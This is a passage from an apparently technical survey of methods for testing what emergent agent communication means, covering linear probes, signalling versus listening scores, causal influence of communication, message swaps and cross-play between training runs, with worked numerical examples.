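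For the unrestricted messages, Patel and colleagues trained linear probes on data from 1,000 episodes. From the navigator's first message, a probe identified the goal's colour 69.7% of the time. There were eight colours, so chance accuracy would be 12.5% if they were equally common. From the oracle's second message, a probe predicted which of four 45-degree ranges the goal's angle from straight ahead fell in, with 58% accuracy. Patel and colleagues compare this with 25% for chance, which assumes that the four ranges were equally common, but a navigator that keeps turning towards its goals will have them in front more often than behind. Each data point was a single step, so near-copies from the same episode may have raised both accuracies.

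The four ranges did not separate left from right, because the second message hardly varied with that difference. The oracle's first message did distinguish left from right. A probe on that message placed the goal in the correct one of eight 45-degree ranges 51% of the time, compared with 12.5% for chance. An investigator who examined only the second message might wrongly conclude that the oracle never told the navigator which way to turn.

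With the two-word messages, most of the weights were close to 0 or 1. Patel and colleagues therefore sorted the messages into three symbols by whether the first word's weight was low, medium or high. When they plotted the goal's position relative to the navigator, each of the oracle's symbols corresponded to a region. They describe these regions as "behind and not visible", "close, in front" and "farther in front". A classifier predicted the oracle's second message from the goal's position with about 89% accuracy. Chance was 33%, because they had balanced the data so that each symbol was equally common.

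This classifier predicted the symbol from the state, which can be much easier than predicting the state from the symbol. The navigator, for example, sent one symbol for red, white and black goals and another for the other five colours. A classifier could predict the symbol from the colour almost perfectly, but if all eight colours were equally common, guessing the colour from the symbol would be right at most 25% of the time.

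Patel and colleagues also tested rival features. They found no strong signal that the oracle's messages conveyed the best next action or the goal's colour, or that the navigator's messages conveyed a direction or whether the goal was in view. Separating the best action from the goal's direction is the same problem as separating "east" from "right". Buildings help, because the shortest way to a goal straight ahead may begin with a turn to get around a wall. Adding a wall while leaving the goal in place would be a more direct test.

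Episodes with two goals also separated the position of a cylinder from the position of the current goal. With only one cylinder on the map, these are the same, and the oracle doesn't need to know the cylinder's colour. With two cylinders, the oracle could tell which was the current goal only if one colour came from the group of three and the other from the group of five. When the colours came from different groups, the current goal's position predicted the oracle's symbol with 84% accuracy, compared with 76% when they came from the same group. This suggests that the oracle used the navigator's symbol to decide which cylinder to describe.

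The navigator's actions only partly matched the labels. It moved forward in 63% of steps after "farther in front", 52% after "close, in front" and 44% after "behind". But it declared a goal found in 0.8% of steps after "behind" and 0.3% after "close, in front", the opposite of what you would expect from the labels. These percentages don't show what caused the actions, because the navigator could often see for itself.

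In one further test, the oracle sent random messages whenever the goal was visible to the navigator, and overall performance didn't change. In another, the researchers put an incorrect goal into the building without changing the oracle's map. The share of goals found was 29%, compared with 85% for the same type of agents in ordinary single-goal episodes. A score that also penalises long routes was 7%, compared with 67%. Patel and colleagues conclude that once the navigator sees a goal, it ignores the oracle and relies on its own camera.

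The oracle used most of its symbols for positions within the navigator's field of view. One of the researchers' explanations is that precise information may be more useful there. But if messages make no difference once the goal is visible, the extra precision can help only when the goal is ahead and hidden, which makes this explanation less convincing. "Close, in front" describes when the oracle sends the symbol, but the navigator may act on it in only some of those situations.

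### Codes that leave features out

Agents don't necessarily have a symbol for every feature they can see. Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, created 1,024 objects with five features, each with four equally likely values. A sender saw one object and sent one of 1,100 symbols, and a receiver had to pick that object out of a pair. The agents succeeded 98.6% of the time using only about 50 symbols, although they had enough to give every object its own name.

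In each run, the messages carried more information about three of the five features than about the other two, and the choice of features was arbitrary. Averaging over about 1,000 runs hides this pattern, because it gives 0.6 bits about each feature, out of a possible 2, as if the symbols conveyed a little about everything. The agents could neglect some features because two random objects agree on any given three only once in 64 pairs. A sender that named three features perfectly and ignored the rest would let the receiver succeed 99.2% of the time.

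When Dessí and colleagues gave the first feature the same value in 75% of objects, the messages carried only 0.07 bits about it, out of a possible 1.15. Information about the other features rose to between 0.76 and 0.84 bits. Agents can therefore leave a feature out of their messages if it rarely distinguishes objects, even if it looks important to a person. These agents learned from error signals that passed back through the messages to the sender, so agents that learn from reward alone might encode different features.

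Their figures also show that testing one feature at a time can miss part of what the messages convey. When the feature values were equally likely, the messages had an entropy of 5.46 bits, but their information about the five separate features added up to only 3.0 bits. If the sender always used the same symbol for the same object, the other 2.4 bits must concern combinations of features.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that a game like this doesn't even require the objects that share a message to have anything in common. They compared discrimination, in which the receiver picks the sender's input out of several candidates, with reconstruction, in which it has to produce a copy of the input and loses more the further off it is. For discrimination between two candidates, the best sender is one that minimises

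Σ P(m)²

In a discrimination game, where the receiver must pick the sender's input out of two candidates, the best sender minimises the probability that two random inputs get the same message. This probability depends on how often each message occurs and not on which inputs share it. A sender could sort photographs into 50 equal groups at random, and a receiver that had memorised the groups would have to guess only when both candidates came from the same group. That happens in 2% of pairs, so the receiver would be right 99% of the time, the same as if the groups were "dogs", "cars" and so on. In a reconstruction game, where the receiver must reproduce the input, the best sender minimises the average variance among inputs that share a message. Those inputs then have to be more alike than inputs drawn at random, provided that at least one available code makes them so.

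The proof assumes a receiver that can learn any grouping, which real networks can't. In experiments with handwritten digits, Ben Zion and colleagues compared each code with random groups of the same sizes. Inputs that shared a message varied 31% less than in random groups after discrimination training, and 64% less after reconstruction training. For pictures of coloured shapes, the reductions were 18% and 48%. The discrimination codes were therefore less coherent than the reconstruction codes, but not arbitrary. Yet on the shapes, agents trained on discrimination picked the target out of 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for those trained on reconstruction. The study measured variation by the distance between inputs in their numerical form, which may not match how similar the inputs look to people.

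Designers can influence which features agents need. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) explains that random distractors allow coarse messages, whereas a distractor that differs from the target in one detail forces the sender to convey that detail. A game with a single target still can't test whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle", because both descriptions fit a blue circle. Using all the blue things as targets makes it possible to distinguish the two meanings. Mu and Goodman proposed games of this kind in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021), with a teacher who has to describe a group of objects that belong to one concept.

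Denamganaï also shows how much the choice of rivals affects a test. In the system studied, one network describes a language model's internal activity in English, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description. Scored by the second network, a description matched the activity it was written for better than descriptions of other activity did in all 320 comparisons. Against versions of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which isn't clearly better than chance. Similarly, an investigator who compares "east" only with features unrelated to the goal can get an equally impressive result without ruling out that the symbol tracks "right".

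### Features missing from the list

All of these tests rank only the features that the investigator thought to include, which can be far from what the agents use. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) showed this by repeating the game with pairs of photographs, in which researchers had looked for words such as "dog". Agents trained with both players seeing the same photographs scored 100% on new photographs and 95% on pairs of random noise, where chance was 50%. Agents trained with different photographs for each player scored 83% on their own task and 87% on noise.

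The agents' success on noise shows that they don't need objects, but they might still use them when given photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore also measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the sender's internal representations, in the receiver's, and in the image features that both received as input. The similarities in the two agents had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with those in the input. For example, the similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

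Bouchacourt and Baroni also kept pairs of noise images fixed and swapped which one was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of pairs, which they take as a sign that the sender compared the two images instead of describing the target. With 100 symbols available, a sender that described only the target could produce nearly the same result, because two different targets would usually get different symbols. But they report the same patterns with as few as two symbols, and such a sender would then change its symbol in at most about half of the pairs. Keeping the target fixed and replacing the other image would test more directly whether the sender compares the images.

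Later researchers have tried to get agents to describe what is in the image. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) uses a game in which the receiver picks from 128 images, and examines what makes agents convey visual content instead of hashes, short codes that identify an image without describing it.

Automatic methods also have trouble telling which feature a symbol tracks. The algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* groups images by a listed attribute and looks for message positions where the symbol is the same throughout a group. For drawings of two shapes, it found a pattern for "both shapes filled", even though the sender didn't specify which shape was which. It found no pattern for the shapes' relative position. It also couldn't always separate two attributes when one determined the other.

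On photographs of people, animals and round objects, agents succeeded about 95% of the time, but differences between their messages barely correlated with differences in the listed attributes. The algorithm still extracted 12 to 25 rules per sender, including one that linked a long sequence of symbols to "skateboarding". The agents may have relied on unlisted features, or they may have given each combination of attributes an unrelated message. The number of rules doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

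An investigator with access to the sender's network can at least estimate how much a list leaves out. If F stands for the listed features of what the sender observes and O for everything it observes, the amount is

H(M|F) − H(M|O)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the message for someone who knows the listed features. The second is the randomness in the sender's own choice, which the investigator can calculate from the probabilities the network gives each symbol. In the table of turns and sectors, the first term is 0.47 bits. If the scout's network always chooses between its symbols with odds of 90 to 10, the second term is also 0.47 bits, and no feature is missing from the list. If the network always gives one symbol a probability of 1, the second term is zero, and the exceptions must depend on something else the scout sees, such as the distance to the goal.

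A gap means that the feature list is incomplete, but it doesn't identify what to add. A long list can also hide a gap, because it splits the log into many small groups, which makes the estimate of H(M|F) too low.

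## Checking that the receiver uses what the symbol carries

The driver could ignore the scout's symbols even if they identified the sector perfectly. Researchers therefore distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend statistically on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where changing the message changes what the receiver does. All the scores described so far measure signalling. In 2019 Lowe and colleagues found a case of signalling without listening, which is surprising because reward gives a sender no incentive to send informative messages that nobody uses.

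### Informative messages that nobody used

At the start of each round of the game, the two agents saw two payoff tables, one for each agent, covering every combination of their actions. They sent each other one symbol in turn, which did not reduce their payoffs, and then acted at the same moment. Their interests partly coincided and partly conflicted. Each agent had two, four or eight actions and, respectively, four, six or ten symbols. Both learned by REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method.

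When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, no signals appeared. The agents settled on one action each or, in games of pure conflict, cycled through their actions. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, so each agent had to work out again what the other would do. The messages now predicted the sender's next action. With two actions, speaker consistency (the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action) was about 0.2 nats, compared with 0.001 for random messages. A perfect announcement of two equally common actions would score 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Context independence was 0.41, compared with 0.14 for random messages.

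To find out whether the messages mattered, the researchers trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery, so a sender's choice of symbol could not affect anything. They calculated speaker consistency from the symbols the senders had chosen, not from the replacements.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
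| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no detectable difference to speaker consistency or reward. In the smallest game, the reward was 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 with intact ones. The messages must therefore have predicted the actions for some reason other than their usefulness.

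The cause was the network design, in which each agent's message output and action output shared the same hidden layers. For the agent to choose actions well, these layers have to represent situations that call for different actions in clearly different ways. A message output connected to them will tend to divide situations along the same lines, even if its own weights are random. The last two rows of the table support this explanation. Agents whose message output received no training had similar scores, while using separate networks removed most of the effect. The receivers had little to gain from using the messages, because the payoffs already provided most of the same information.

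Lowe and colleagues measured information about actions, but the same mechanism could make symbols falsely appear to refer to the world. If a scout had to fly to the goal itself, its hidden layers would need to represent the sector, and an untrained message output using those layers could then send symbols that correlate with the sector. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that such cases are common, although agents often have shared layers. A good safeguard is to train a control group with scrambled messages. The real agents' signalling score then has to exceed the control group's, which may be well above the score for random symbols.

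### Changing the message and nothing else

The direct test of listening is to give the receiver a different message in an otherwise identical situation. Lowe and colleagues turned this into a score, the causal influence of communication (CIC), which takes five steps:

1. Generate a game and record what each agent observes.
2. Take from the sender's network the probability p(m) that it sends each symbol m in this game.
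3. Feed each symbol to the receiver, leaving the rest of its input unchanged, and read off the probability p(a|m) of each action a.
4. Multiply the two to get p(a,m), and add these products over the symbols to get p(a).
5. Calculate Σ p(a,m) log(p(a,m) / (p(a) × p(m))) and average the results over many games.

Suppose the goal lies in the east or the west, and the driver starts facing north or south, with all four combinations equally common. The scout sends A for 90% of eastern goals and 10% of western ones, and B otherwise. A driver facing north turns right with probability 0.95 after an A and 0.05 after a B. For a driver facing south, these two probabilities are swapped. When the goal is in the east and the driver faces north, the probability of a right turn is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86.

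| Symbol and turn | p(a,m) | p(a) × p(m) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.855 | 0.774 | 0.123 |
| A, left | 0.045 | 0.126 | −0.067 |
| B, right | 0.005 | 0.086 | −0.021 |
| B, left | 0.095 | 0.014 | 0.262 |

The contributions add up to about 0.30 bits. The other three kinds of episode give the same figure by symmetry, so the CIC is about 0.30 bits.

Counting symbols and turns over the whole log would have given a mutual information of zero, because half of the As come before a right turn and half before a left turn, and the same is true of the Bs. Researchers call this pooled measure instantaneous coordination. It fails to detect that the driver is listening because the correct response to a symbol depends on the heading. CIC avoids the problem by calculating the probabilities within each game, where the receiver's view is fixed, and then averaging the results.

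Pooled counts can also make the receiver appear to be listening when it isn't. If the scout and the driver both see the goal, and the driver relies on its own camera, the scout's symbols will correlate strongly with the driver's turns even though the messages have no effect. High instantaneous coordination, which Lowe and colleagues list as sufficient evidence of listening, is therefore sufficient only if the sender's message and the receiver's action have no such common cause.

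Lowe and colleagues report average CICs of 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303 for their own agents in the three sizes of game. The reported minimums, for a message with no effect, were 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, although the formula should give 0 in that case. These minimums are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols available. The calculation would produce exactly this offset if it averaged p(a,m) over the symbols in step 4 instead of adding it up. If that is the explanation, the true averages are 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats, so the messages had almost no influence.

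The score was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. These two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the 2% margin grows with the minimum, from 0.028 nats with 4 symbols to 0.046 nats with 10. Comparing published CIC values requires knowing which value stands for no influence in each case.

Another weakness of CIC is that it weights each symbol by how likely the sender is to use it. If the scout always sent A for an eastern goal, B would have no weight in those episodes, and the CIC would be 0 however closely the driver followed the symbols. The more consistent a code becomes, the more CIC can understate its influence. Giving both symbols equal weight avoids this, and the driver then scores 0.71 bits regardless of how often the scout sends each symbol.

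In the game in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), one agent saw a fruit and the other saw two tools, and they exchanged symbols until one of them picked a tool. For each message, the researchers compared the receiver's next step with its average next step after random replacement messages, all weighted equally, while holding fixed everything else that could affect it, including its memory. Among agents with memory, a channel raised success from 88.5% to 97.4%. The average effect of a message was 3.0 from the agent with the fruit to the agent with the tools, and 1.8 in the other direction. In agents trained with a blocked channel, both effects were about 0.1 or less.

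The agent with the tools usually made the final choice, which may be why it was the more responsive of the two. But the measure covers the receiver's next message as well as its choice of tool, so part of the effect could be one symbol prompting another without changing the outcome.

Influence can also change during training. In *Mastering emergent language* (2019), a guide sent messages to a learner navigating a simulated environment. CIC tended to fall as training continued, which the researchers attribute to the learner becoming more confident and relying less on guidance. The test should therefore use the same saved copy of the agents that produced the log of states and messages.

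One-step scores miss delayed effects. A driver that has already received nine As may carry on whatever the tenth symbol is, because it still remembers the others. Peters and colleagues describe a score for longer episodes, which measures how much knowing the receiver's past messages reduces uncertainty about its action, given everything else it has seen and done. This can be hard to estimate because long histories rarely repeat. Replacing all the messages from some point onwards and watching where the receiver goes is often simpler.

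### Silencing the channel and swapping messages

Many researchers test listening by switching the channel off. For example, *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening as the gain in reward when communication is on. It also shows an episode in which a blind agent turns back towards its prey one step after a partner broadcasts the discovery. Replaying that step without the broadcast would show whether the agent would have turned anyway.

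Performance could drop after silencing even if the messages had carried no information. Neural networks often perform poorly on inputs unlike those they trained on, and a row of zeros in place of a message may be such an input. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without.

Comparing agents with and without a channel has problems too. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that adding a channel also adds network capacity, which may help agents learn even if they never use the channel to communicate. Agents without a channel may also find another way to signal. In the game with fruit and tools, agents with memory but no channel used the decision to continue or stop as a rudimentary signal, and they succeeded more often than agents with neither (88.5% compared with 84.8%). Training with scrambled messages at least keeps the network the same size.

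A small drop in success is hard to interpret. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) reports a test in which two trained agents on a 6-by-6 grid received the constant message 0 in place of each other's messages. The constant was one of their ordinary symbols, so the test avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The agents' success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6% when they could see the whole grid, and from 31.89% to 30.26% when they could see only part of it. The paper treats the first result as confirmation that the agents actively used the messages. But distinguishing 89.4% from 88.6% at the usual 5% level would take about 12,000 independent episodes in each condition, and the second pair would take about 6,000. Even a reliable difference of this size would mean that the messages rarely decided the outcome.

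Replacing a message with a real one from another episode is usually more informative than removing the message. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues compared the two methods in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026). Their agents were language models that write an answer by repeatedly revising a draft. A sender passed a receiver four short vectors instead of text. In one task, the agents answered science questions with eight options, and each agent had one of the two facts needed.

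| Message delivered to the receiver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The matching message | 80.8% |
| None | 72.6% |
| A message from a different question | 46.8% |

Silencing would suggest that the messages contributed 8.2 percentage points, while the swap shows a difference of 34 points between right and wrong messages. The receiver could often manage without a message, but when it got one, the content strongly affected its answer. An investigator who wants to know whether the receiver uses the content of messages therefore needs the figure from the swap.

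Changing the symbol can have a large effect on what the receiver does without the receiver responding appropriately. A driver that always went one sector clockwise of the one signalled would react to every change of symbol but never reach the goal. To test for this, Gazzaev and colleagues also changed the sender's fact in an artificial lookup task while keeping the receiver's own information the same. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9%. Its accuracy was also 72.9% with matching messages, and 8.6% with no message.

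However, the researchers trained the channel with supervision, so these messages were not an invented code. For the science questions, they also explicitly encouraged messages to preserve the correct answer. The experiment therefore supports the method more than it shows what agents develop when they learn from reward alone.

A message swapped in from a random episode will sometimes fit the current state by chance. With four equally common sectors, a driver that depended entirely on a perfect scout would still be expected to reach the goal in 25% of swapped episodes. A swap can also create contradictions that never occurred in training, such as a message for "south" when the driver can see the goal in the north. Using only messages consistent with what the receiver sees avoids this.

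With more than two agents, the investigator can swap messages between them. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) does this in a system that plans routes for many agents at once. Performance fell sharply in larger teams, although the agents still received complete, realistic messages.

After a sender's private state changes, Wu and Xiao replace its update with silence, another token from the same sender, the token for the old state, or an erroneous token. They then measure how accurately the receiver identifies the new state. If any token worked as well as the right one, the receiver would be reacting to the arrival of a message and not to its content. They also compare these effects with those in episodes where the state stayed the same, to separate the value of new information from the general value of hearing from the partner.

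Random variation in the sender's messages can sometimes replace a deliberate intervention. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) examines large language models that exchange numbers before playing simple strategic games. In one-shot games with fixed personalities, the messages vary while the situation stays the same, so a link between a message and the receiver's decision is good evidence that the receiver is using the message. Testing every combination separately at the 5% level would give about 3 significant results out of 57 by chance. The agents' own messages gave about seven times as many, while random numbers presented in the same way gave no more than expected by chance. This shows that the receivers responded to something about the numbers, but not which feature of the game, if any, a number stood for. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, draws a similarly limited conclusion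 from an intervention on symbols in a purpose-built task, without claiming that the symbols have a meaning in natural language.

### Agents trained to signal or to listen

Training sometimes includes a reward for the same quantity an investigator wants to measure. Researchers usually add this reward because agents often never start communicating, since neither side can learn alone. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, added two terms to the training objective to address this problem. The first favours senders whose messages vary between situations but are fairly predictable within each one. The second favours receivers whose actions change when messages do.

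In one task, each agent saw a handwritten digit, and the receiver had to give the sum of the two digits. Without the extra terms, none of 50 training runs developed useful communication. With the signalling term alone, 98% did, with the listening term alone, 88% did, and with both, all of them did.

The signalling term directly raises the mutual information between messages and what the sender has experienced, so a high value mainly shows that training achieved its objective. The term doesn't specify which part of the sender's experience the messages should reflect, so a scout could satisfy it by reporting its own battery level. Eccles and colleagues themselves note that most senders that maximise the term would earn little reward. If messages carry information about a particular feature that matters to the task, that is still some evidence, because the term alone wouldn't favour that feature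 over others. The best baseline is a sender trained with the same term but with scrambled messages.

The same caution applies to listening. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) describes agents trained to send messages that influence the receiver's choices, so a high influence score partly reflects that training. A message can also influence the receiver without referring to anything. Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the sender for influence and saw no benefit. Their explanation for the digit task is that, with a fixed receiver, the most influential way to choose symbols doesn't depend on what the sender sees.

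Because the scores were partly a product of training, Eccles and colleagues also tested behaviour. In their game Treasure Hunt, treasure lies at the bottom of one of four vertical tunnels. One agent, the finder, moves along a passage below the tunnels and can see but not reach the treasure. The other, the collector, can reach it but sees only a small area around itself. The finder can send one of five symbols at every step. The researchers analysed two training runs, one with the median reward and one with the highest. In the median run, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel 75% of the time when the finder sent symbol 2.

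The researchers then took over the channel after 100 steps and sent only the symbol that pointed most strongly to one tunnel. They measured how long the collector took to get deep into that tunnel, to a point just before the treasure would have come into view. In the median run, the average time fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1, and in the best run from 85.4 to 41.3. Like playing back an alarm call, this tests whether the symbol alone produces the response that its apparent meaning predicts. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also sent other symbols constantly, because any steady signal might make the collector more decisive.

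After symbol 4 in the median run, the treasure was almost equally likely to be in any of the tunnels (between 20% and 28% each), yet the collector moved down in 73% of steps. The symbol may have worked as a command to keep going, or it may have been common when the collector was already moving down. Sending symbol 4 at other moments would distinguish these possibilities.

### Reading the receiver's expectations

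Behavioural tests can show that a symbol influences the receiver, but often can't show whether it works as a description or a command. In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) worried that common designs favour commands because the message feeds directly into the receiver's rule for choosing actions. They gave their receiver a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will observe. This model combines the message with the receiver's current view to form a belief about what lies ahead. The receiver acts on that belief, and a decoder can turn it into a picture.

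The sender saw a whole map with two corridors and a flag in one of them. The receiver saw only one pixel in each direction and had time to explore only one corridor, so without help it could succeed only about half the time. Its decoded beliefs showed the flag but also parts of the route to it. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which only the flag's position changed, and expect more varied worlds to produce more specific pictures.

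The pictures can't show whether a message was a description or a command. The world model learned from what the receiver saw after each message. If a symbol worked purely as the command "go left", the receiver would go left, see the left corridor, and learn to expect that view after the symbol. In this task, the corridor with the flag is always the one to take, so "the flag is on the left" and "go left" always apply in the same situations.

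A picture also doesn't prove that the belief affects what the receiver does. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky report CIC and the receiver's weights on its message inputs as evidence of listening. The weights spread out as success rose above 50%, but they are weaker evidence than CIC. Lowe and colleagues explain that weights of zero would rule out listening, but their own agents hardly used the messages even though their message weights were about as large as their payoff weights.

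Messages can match the state very closely without producing the best teamwork. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents that jointly steered a point around a star-shaped curve. Each saw one coordinate of the point well and the other only coarsely or not at all. The researchers compared communicating agents with non-communicating ones and with a centralised system, whose messages drew directly on both agents' internal states.

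Nomura and colleagues scored the messages by checking whether the point was in similar places when the messages were similar. The separate agents' messages matched the point's position best, ahead of the centralised system's. But when the agents had incomplete views, the centralised system traced the curve best, and the separate agents came second with communication and last without it. Ranking the systems by how well their messages matched the point's position would therefore have put the top two in the wrong order for tracing the curve.

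Nomura and colleagues suggest that the agents' action rules made poor use of the information. The agents learned these rules by imitating expert demonstrations, so they never learned from their own failures to coordinate. When the researchers stopped the trained agents from exchanging messages, performance fell consistently only if each agent was completely blind to one coordinate. With partial views, the results with and without messages largely overlapped.

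The system's design is a likely reason. Each agent infers a message from its own observations, and training makes the two agents' messages nearly identical. At every step, an agent uses whichever message, its own or its partner's, better explains what it has recently seen. When the channel is cut, each agent still has its own message, which is often almost as good as its partner's.

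## Comparing meanings across training runs

All the tests so far examine one pair of agents. If we train the same agents again from a different random starting point, they may settle on a different code, so we have to compare several runs to say what agents generally learn from a task. Three questions need separate answers: whether each run's code carries the feature, whether the runs divide the states in the same way, and whether agents from one run can read messages from another.

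One scout might have a symbol for each sector, while a scout from another run has one symbol for "north or west" and one for "east or south". Both codes carry information about the sector, but they divide the sectors differently. Even if both scouts have a symbol for every sector, one might send A for north and the other A for south, and then neither driver could correctly interpret the other scout's messages.

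### Why names don't carry over

Skyrms explains that in Lewis's game, relabelling the symbols doesn't change how well a signalling system works, and that learning settles on one labelling by reinforcing whichever pairings happen to succeed early. Symbol A in one run and symbol A in another therefore share only their place in the list of symbols.

Averaging tables of P(s|m) over runs is therefore a mistake. Suppose two scouts from separate runs each complete 400 episodes, with 100 goals in each sector, and each uses every symbol 100 times. The posteriors below are in the order north, east, south, west.

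| Symbol | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.475, 0.075, 0.425, 0.025 |
| B | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.05, 0, 0.10, 0.85 | 0.05, 0.025, 0.45, 0.475 |
| D | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.025, 0.45, 0.075, 0.45 |

Averaging the runs makes A look like a word for "north or south", a meaning it has in neither run. The messages carry 1.20 bits of information about the sector in run 1 and 1.13 bits in run 2, but the averaged table contains only 0.56 bits. With more runs, every row would approach the base rates and the information would approach zero, even if each scout had a perfect code.

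Scores that don't depend on the symbols' names, such as mutual information and best-guess accuracy, can safely be averaged across runs. They show whether the symbols carry information about the feature, but two runs with the same score can divide the states differently.

### Matching the symbols of two runs

To compare the divisions, the investigator relabels one run's symbols to match the other's as well as possible. This requires a measure of agreement, such as the probability that both scouts would send the same symbol for the same state. Toquebiau and colleagues use this measure, under the name population coherence, for agents that trained together in groups of ten. Those agents share a channel, so their symbols need no relabelling. For separate runs, with r(m) as the run 2 symbol that we pair with symbol m from run 1, it becomes

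agreement = Σ P(s) Σ P₁(m|s) × P₂(r(m)|s)

The outer sum is over states and the inner one over symbols. If we leave the names as they are, the two scouts agree 11% of the time. Four symbols allow 24 relabellings. The best one pairs A, B, C and D in run 1 with B, D, A and C in run 2, and raises the agreement to 72%. Ten symbols would allow over 3.6 million relabellings, but standard assignment algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

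Agreement of 72% is about as high as two such scouts could reach, because each varies its choice of symbol even when the state is the same. If the scout from run 1 saw the same state twice, it would repeat its symbol 73% of the time. After relabelling, no posterior differs by more than 0.05 between the runs, which is within the sampling error for 100 uses of each symbol, so the two runs divide the sectors alike.

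Searching for the best relabelling also inflates the measured agreement, since the best of 24 relabellings will score above average even for random codes. The investigator can measure this inflation by shuffling run 2's symbols among its episodes and repeating the search. For logs of this size, the best agreement after shuffling averages about 28%, compared with 25% for a relabelling picked at random. If run 2 had only 20 episodes, the best agreement after shuffling would average about 40%. The investigator can also guard against the inflation by choosing the relabelling on half of the episodes and measuring agreement on the other half.

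Two runs can beat the shuffled result even if they divide the states differently. If run 1's scout is compared with one that always sends A for north or west and B for east or south, the best relabelling gives 45% agreement. That is far above chance, although the second scout never distinguishes north from west. Synonyms can make agreement look too low. If a scout alternates between two symbols for north, a one-to-one relabelling counts half of its northern messages as disagreements, so the investigator should merge synonyms first.

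Agreement can also be high because the messages carry little or no information, as when two scouts always send A. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) reports a less extreme case, based on three seeds. When agents accepted every message that a partner proposed, their messages became very similar, but the variety of messages fell sharply and agents were poor at using them to find the right image. Agreement should therefore be reported together with how much information each code carries.

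A relabelling gives stronger evidence if it works for states that were not used to choose it. *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication* (2023) trained a speaker on 100 classes of images and, separately, a listener on 99 of them. The listener then learned a translation between the two sets of symbols for the shared classes, and was tested on whether it could identify images of the remaining class from the speaker's translated symbol. The researchers repeated this 100 times, leaving out a different class each time, and used random symbols as a control. This test suits codes in which similar things have similar symbols. If four sectors have unrelated names, a translation of three of them reveals the fourth only by elimination.

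### Pairing agents from different runs

Cross-play directly tests whether agents from one training run can read messages from another, by pairing a sender from one run with a receiver from the other. Researchers compare the result with self-play, in which agents play with their training partners. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that self-play training often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents that trained together.

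*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game that has no messages. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. When they play with agents from another run, they match about once in nine attempts.

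They also tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about colour or rank. Twelve agents trained by the same method averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

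These agents differed in network design as well as random seed, because they came from four designs with three seeds each. Another self-play agent that Hu and colleagues tested scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. They had picked that agent for its cross-play score, so it may not be typical. Even so, a study of how much codes vary between runs should change only the seed.

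Wu and Xiao found no two matching token maps in ten runs of a task in which agents tell each other a private state with three possible values. A token from the partner a receiver had trained with raised the receiver's probability for the correct state from 0.334 to 0.803. Across the 90 pairings of a sender and receiver from different runs, the average change was +0.001, and communication made performance worse in 51 of them. A receiver with a different map will confidently take some tokens to mean the wrong state. Some pairings had more compatible codes by chance, and these also gained more from communication over the whole episode (r = 0.712).

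Each direction of communication within a pair also needs its own comparison. Bouchacourt and Baroni report that their agents developed idiolects, so an agent playing with itself would not fully understand its own messages.

Poor cross-play is ambiguous on its own. The runs may have used different names for the same states or divided the states differently, or the receivers may have adapted to their own partners' mistakes. Repeating cross-play after relabelling tests the first explanation.

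### Chauhan and Bera's 25 runs

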